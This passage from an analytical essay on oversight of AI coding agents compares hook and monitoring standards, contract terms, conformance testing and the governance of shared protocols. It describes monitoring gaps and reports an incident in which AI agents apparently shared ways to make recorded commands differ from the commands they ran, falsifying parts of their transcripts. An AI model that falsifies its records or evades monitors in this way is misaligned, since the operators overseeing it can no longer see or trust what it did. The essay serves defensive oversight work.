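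The lowest of the draft's three levels requires only two hook events and six kinds of tool. Vendors could adopt that level quickly, but they could also stop there and advertise that they comply.

One of the draft's defaults would weaken outside monitors. When several hooks check the same action, the host denies it only if they all do. A recording script like Elastic's, which approves everything, would override every denial by a security monitor on the same machine. Customers can choose a stricter setting. Another passage of the draft gives priority to the strictest answer, so the default may be a mistake that a later version will correct.

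In June 2026 Microsoft launched its Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points in an agent's run where a single policy file from the customer can apply, whatever framework the agent uses. Its test cases give implementations of the specification in different programming languages the same description of an action and check that their verdicts agree. They don't check whether the agent described the action correctly or consulted the policy at all. Another project, *Agent Control Standard*, has the same initials, so a contract that required "ACS" would have to specify which one.

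The proposals also differ on whether an agent's action should go ahead when the monitor fails. AARTS allows the action by default (fail-open), Microsoft's specification blocks it (fail-closed), and AARM prohibits compliant monitors from failing open. Until one of these proposals is widely adopted, a customer has to write the behaviour it wants into the contract instead of naming a standard.

### A portable description of the harness

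A customer could also ask what is in the harness and what has changed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a common record that divides any harness into eight parts: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox, permissions, checks on the work, and how it handles retries and time limits.

The sandbox and permissions are treated separately because each can fail while the other works. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it had no permission to delete, and no approval rule can contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. A vendor that reports a single "security layer" doesn't tell the customer which of these failures could happen.

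For each release, the vendor would describe all eight parts and list which may change later. For each run, the harness would record its configuration at the start, any important changes during the run and who requested and authorised them, and its state at the end. Gertler and colleagues filled in an example from Claude Code's public documentation and found that Claude Code doesn't produce any of the three run records itself.

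Such a record would have made the Monitor gap easy to find. The new tool would have appeared in the release's tool list, and a short script could have compared that list with the operator's hook filters. Gertler and colleagues expect that institutional buyers and the organisers of benchmark rankings are most likely to demand the record. They cite the US government's push for lists of software components as evidence that partial disclosure can make software easier to audit. Vendors may object that the record reveals how their product works, though a list of tools reveals much less than source code.

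The record's reliability also depends on the software that writes it. An agent that can switch off an approval step may be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the record stored where the agent can't edit it and compared with independent observations.

### Who governs the shared protocols

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation's top-tier members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Linux Foundation, 2025), so the companies whose agents need watching help to fund and direct the foundation.

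Vendors have limited formal power over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that the foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. MCP's governance rules give seats to individuals and reserve none for companies. However, maintainers can still work for vendors, and those who do may find it hard to vote for a change their employer opposes.

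Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol* reports that MCP now also requires at least 12 months between the formal deprecation of a feature and its removal. This is four times the notice that EU law requires of banks, and it shows that people who build for coding agents can accept such a rule. But the rule covers only the protocol. A vendor can stop supporting a feature that remains in the specification, and MCP doesn't define the hooks in Claude Code or Codex.

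The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Interceptors Working Group wants to define standard points at which outside code can check or alter what an agent does, including operations outside MCP. The group formed because developers keep building gateways and proxies that don't work with one another. Degiorgio, an engineer at Bloomberg, has argued from the company's use of interceptors that a standard must specify the order in which they run and what happens when one fails. The proposal is still a draft, according to MCP's list of active work.

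AARM began at a single company, Vanta, which sells compliance software. In April, Errico (2026), a Vanta employee, announced in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* that the company had given the specification to the alliance, a non-profit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists four co-chairs, including Errico, and invites buyers and users to join. AARTS remains with its original authors, who have promised to hand it over once enough others take part. None of these bodies can compel a vendor to adopt anything.

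### Model terms for a pre-tool hook

A customer with enough money at stake can hold a vendor to terms by contract. For example, a bank with 3,000 developers that is choosing a coding agent could ask for terms on the hook that runs before each tool call, similar to the EU rules on account interfaces that the bank already has to follow.

| Duty on banks | Term for the hook | How the customer checks |
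|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice of changes | Three months' notice before an event or field disappears or changes meaning, except for documented emergencies | Compares the fields in each release with those in the last |
| A test facility | A test version of each release two working days before the customer has to install it | Runs its own set of actions on the test version |
| An interface as good as the one customers use | Every action that the vendor's own monitor sees, with the same details and at the same time | Compares the hook's records with the vendor's monitoring records |
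| All the account data that customers can see (in the next EU rules) | Every new tool fires the hook from its first release, under the right category | Tries each tool on the release's list |
| Quarterly performance figures | Published figures for missed events, timeouts and days until repair, for each kind of tool | Keeps its own count |

The first term requires three months' notice only for removals and changes of meaning, because notice of every release would be impractical for a product that changes almost daily. Additions need no notice if the hook covers them immediately.

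The Monitor gap came from filters that named only Bash, so a contract term that only required the hook to fire would not have closed it. With the category in the contract, the bank's rule for shell commands would have applied to Monitor from the first day. If the vendor had put Monitor in the wrong category, the bank would have had two days to find the mistake by trying the new tool in the test version.

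The vendor will probably resist equal access the most. Its own monitor may read the full reasoning that the vendor withholds from customers. The bank could concede the reasoning but should concede little else, because a missing field can make a rule impossible to apply. Ferrando proves that if two situations look identical to a monitor but call for different answers, no monitor using that information can be right in both. If the hook shows that the agent is sending a report but omits the destination, even a better monitor can't apply a rule that depends on the destination.

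The figures need to be separate for each kind of tool. British banking guidelines allow 0.5% downtime. A hook that missed 0.5% of tool calls would miss one call in every two sessions of average length in Zhu and colleagues' logs. That might be tolerable if the misses were random. But if a new tool accounted for 0.3% of calls and the hook missed all of them, the overall figure would still look excellent.

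The contract also needs a remedy that works faster than a lawsuit. The bank could ask to keep using the previous version, with continued access to the model, until the vendor repairs the hook. It could also ask for fallback access modeled on the banking rules. If five test actions in a row failed to reach the hook, the bank could run the same model in another harness at the price it already pays. The contract has to fix that price because a vendor can make outside harnesses more expensive, as Anthropic did. But fallback access would help little unless the bank keeps the second harness configured and its developers know how to use it.

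A company with 20 developers won't get such terms by asking. It might get them if a government department or an industry association negotiated them first and published the text, because the vendor would already have built what the terms require. Errico hopes that large customers will write AARM into their contracts, giving vendors a reason to support it.

Contracts don't help researchers who aren't customers. Only a statute could require vendors to offer them such terms, and no current AI law does. Lawmakers would do best to start with the terms that outsiders can check, such as the notice period. A statute would still take years, so large customers have reason not to wait for one.

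### What a daily test is worth

Every one of these terms depends on somebody noticing a breach. A conformance test runs a fixed set of harmless actions and checks that each one reaches the monitor and that a refusal stops it. Its value can be estimated from three numbers. If a vendor makes r releases a month, a share p of them silently reduce coverage, and it takes d days until someone notices, then

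uncovered days per month ≈ r × p × d.

Suppose a vendor ships 20 releases a month and 1% of them reduce coverage, creating one new gap about every five months. If customers take 30 days to notice each gap, they average 6 uncovered days a month. If a daily test reveals each gap within a day, the average falls to 0.2 days, or about five hours.

The formula assumes that each gap ends when someone notices it. This holds only if the operator can immediately block the affected tool or return to the previous version, because the vendor's own repair may take weeks. The formula also assumes that gaps don't overlap, which becomes unrealistic when they last long. For gaps of about 200 days, the length of the Monitor gap, it gives 40 uncovered days in a month. If gaps instead start at random and may overlap, at least one would be open about 74% of the time, or 22 days a month.

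Twenty releases a month is close to Claude Code's pace in autumn 2026, but the 1% is only a guess. Claude Code's version number rose by 239 between the release that introduced Monitor and the 4 December release. If those versions included two silent reductions, p would be slightly below 0.01. Nobody has counted the silent reductions, and a count would miss any that are still undiscovered.

A test also misses some gaps. If it finds 70% of all gaps within a day and the rest still take 30 days to find, the average delay is 9.7 days. The operator then has about 1.9 uncovered days a month, nearly ten times as many as with a perfect test. Improving the test's coverage is therefore worth more than running it every hour.

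New tools are the easiest gap to miss, because a fixed set of actions written in March can't include a tool released in April. The test should read the list of tools from each release and fail if any tool has no matching action. The actions also need more variety than *guardscope*'s fixed set. The test has to run in every environment, too. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's cloud agent ignores hook commands written for PowerShell, so an operator's hook could work on every Windows laptop and do nothing in the cloud.

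A passed test is evidence only for the actions it included. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes deciding in advance which claims each kind of evidence may support, and keeping those rules outside any one vendor's product. For example, the bank could accept a passed test as proof that the hook handled those actions in that version, but not as proof that the monitor covers every action.

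The test costs less than the other arrangements because a script can replay the actions without calling a language model, and one engineer could maintain it part-time. A university or a foundation could also test each release once and publish the results, as AI Forensics did for TikTok's missing videos. This would help small companies most, since they can't negotiate terms but could use the published results.

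### Software and measurements outside the vendor's control

An operator that runs an open-source harness doesn't need the vendor to promise to keep the hooks, though it still depends on the model's supplier. OpenAI has published the code of Codex's command-line program, and the payments company Block gave its agent, goose, to the Agentic AI Foundation. An operator that maintains its own copy of either has to merge security fixes itself.

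The operator may also get worse results with an open harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of mobile programming tasks on which the same Claude model completed 12% in Cursor and 2% in the open-source OpenCode. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the model completed six in one and one in the other, and the sixfold difference is less reliable than the percentages suggest. But if developers find the open harness even slightly worse, some will go back to the vendor's, and the operator's monitor, however good, will cover an agent that few people use.

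Comparing the hook's record with one from the kernel or the network can reveal that the vendor has narrowed what the hook reports, though it doesn't prevent the vendor from doing so. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, by showing that its diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory.

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 showed another reason to keep an independent record. According to Gertler and colleagues, an independent investigation found that OpenAI's agents had shared ways to make recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained falsified parts, though these were small. A monitor with only those transcripts could have judged every recorded command correctly and still been wrong about what the agents had done.

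An operator can't take such measurements on the vendor's machines, so a customer that values the measurements has to settle where the agent runs before negotiating about hooks.

### Slower development, private code and new targets

Vendors can fairly object that fixed interfaces slow development, because supporting each old event takes engineering time and can rule out a better design. The model terms limit this burden by restricting removals while leaving the vendor free to add events. Because the notice period might discourage additions, a vendor could also label new events as experimental and exempt them from it. The contract would then have to name the events that can't be experimental, starting with the one before each tool call. Otherwise, the vendor could label every event experimental. Even these duties would be heavy for small vendors and volunteer projects, so a statute should probably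 exempt them.

Monitors collect private material. To judge whether a developer wanted an agent to delete a folder, a monitor has to read the conversation, which may contain unreleased code, customers' data and remarks the developer wouldn't want a manager to read. AARTS would forbid monitors from sending such material to outside services without the user's explicit consent, and would keep logs on the local machine by default. Local storage is the more dependable protection, because an employee isn't entirely free to refuse when an employer asks for consent.

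A monitor often collects more data than it needs to apply its rules. In one of Ferrando's examples, a rule requires approval before an agent repairs a system. The monitor can apply this rule without seeing the credential behind the approval if a trusted check confirms the approval. It takes work to decide which fields each rule needs, but if the monitor collects only those fields, less of the operator's data is exposed if someone steals the monitor's records.

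Theft is a serious risk because any required access point can attract attackers. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several of these companies and, according to news reports, reached the systems used for wiretaps. That November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to law enforcement requests.

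The comparison is a stronger objection to some designs than to others. A wiretap system lets outsiders secretly read the communications of a company's customers from a central place. A hook on an operator's own machine gives access to that operator, and an attacker who takes control of it gains one organisation's data. A monitoring firm that collects sessions from hundreds of customers on its servers is much closer to a wiretap system, and so is a permanent remote connection that the law gives a regulator. Errico warns that a monitor itself becomes a valuable target, since whoever controls it can approve anything.

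The safer design keeps the access point local and limits its powers. A compromised hook that can only observe and deny may leak data or stop work, but it can't approve a dangerous action. Anthropic similarly limits hook approvals in Cowork. Fail-closed settings help against an attacker who disables the monitor. AARTS recommends them for organisations that face such threats, although its default is fail-open.

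### Monitors with interests of their own

Firms that monitor AI agents may depend on the companies that make those agents. Apollo Research, for example, depends on OpenAI for Codex's hooks and for its evaluators' access. A firm whose monitor uses a language model to score actions may also have to buy that model from a company it monitors. A firm that depends on a vendor may hesitate to publish a finding that would make it lose access, even if the vendor never makes a threat.

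Commercial interests also influence the standards. Gen, which wrote AARTS, sells security software. Geordie AI's *Geordie extends Microsoft partnership to support Agent Control Specification* announces that the company, which sells agent security, will help shape that specification as a Microsoft partner. Microsoft (2026) launched the specification with praise from an executive of Arize AI, whose product displays the records the specification generates. These firms know more than most about what monitors need, so excluding them would produce worse standards. But they gain if every customer has to buy a monitor, so they have less reason to ask whether a cheap conformance test would be enough.

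Operators can reduce the risk from a monitor that has grown too close to a vendor by making sure they can replace it quickly, for instance within a week. Ferrando shows that replacing a monitor doesn't change the system's decisions as long as the new one gives the same answers in a common format, including when it fails or responds late. Operators should also run the conformance test themselves, or leave it to someone who sells neither agents nor monitors, because a monitoring firm has little reason to advertise what its product can't detect.
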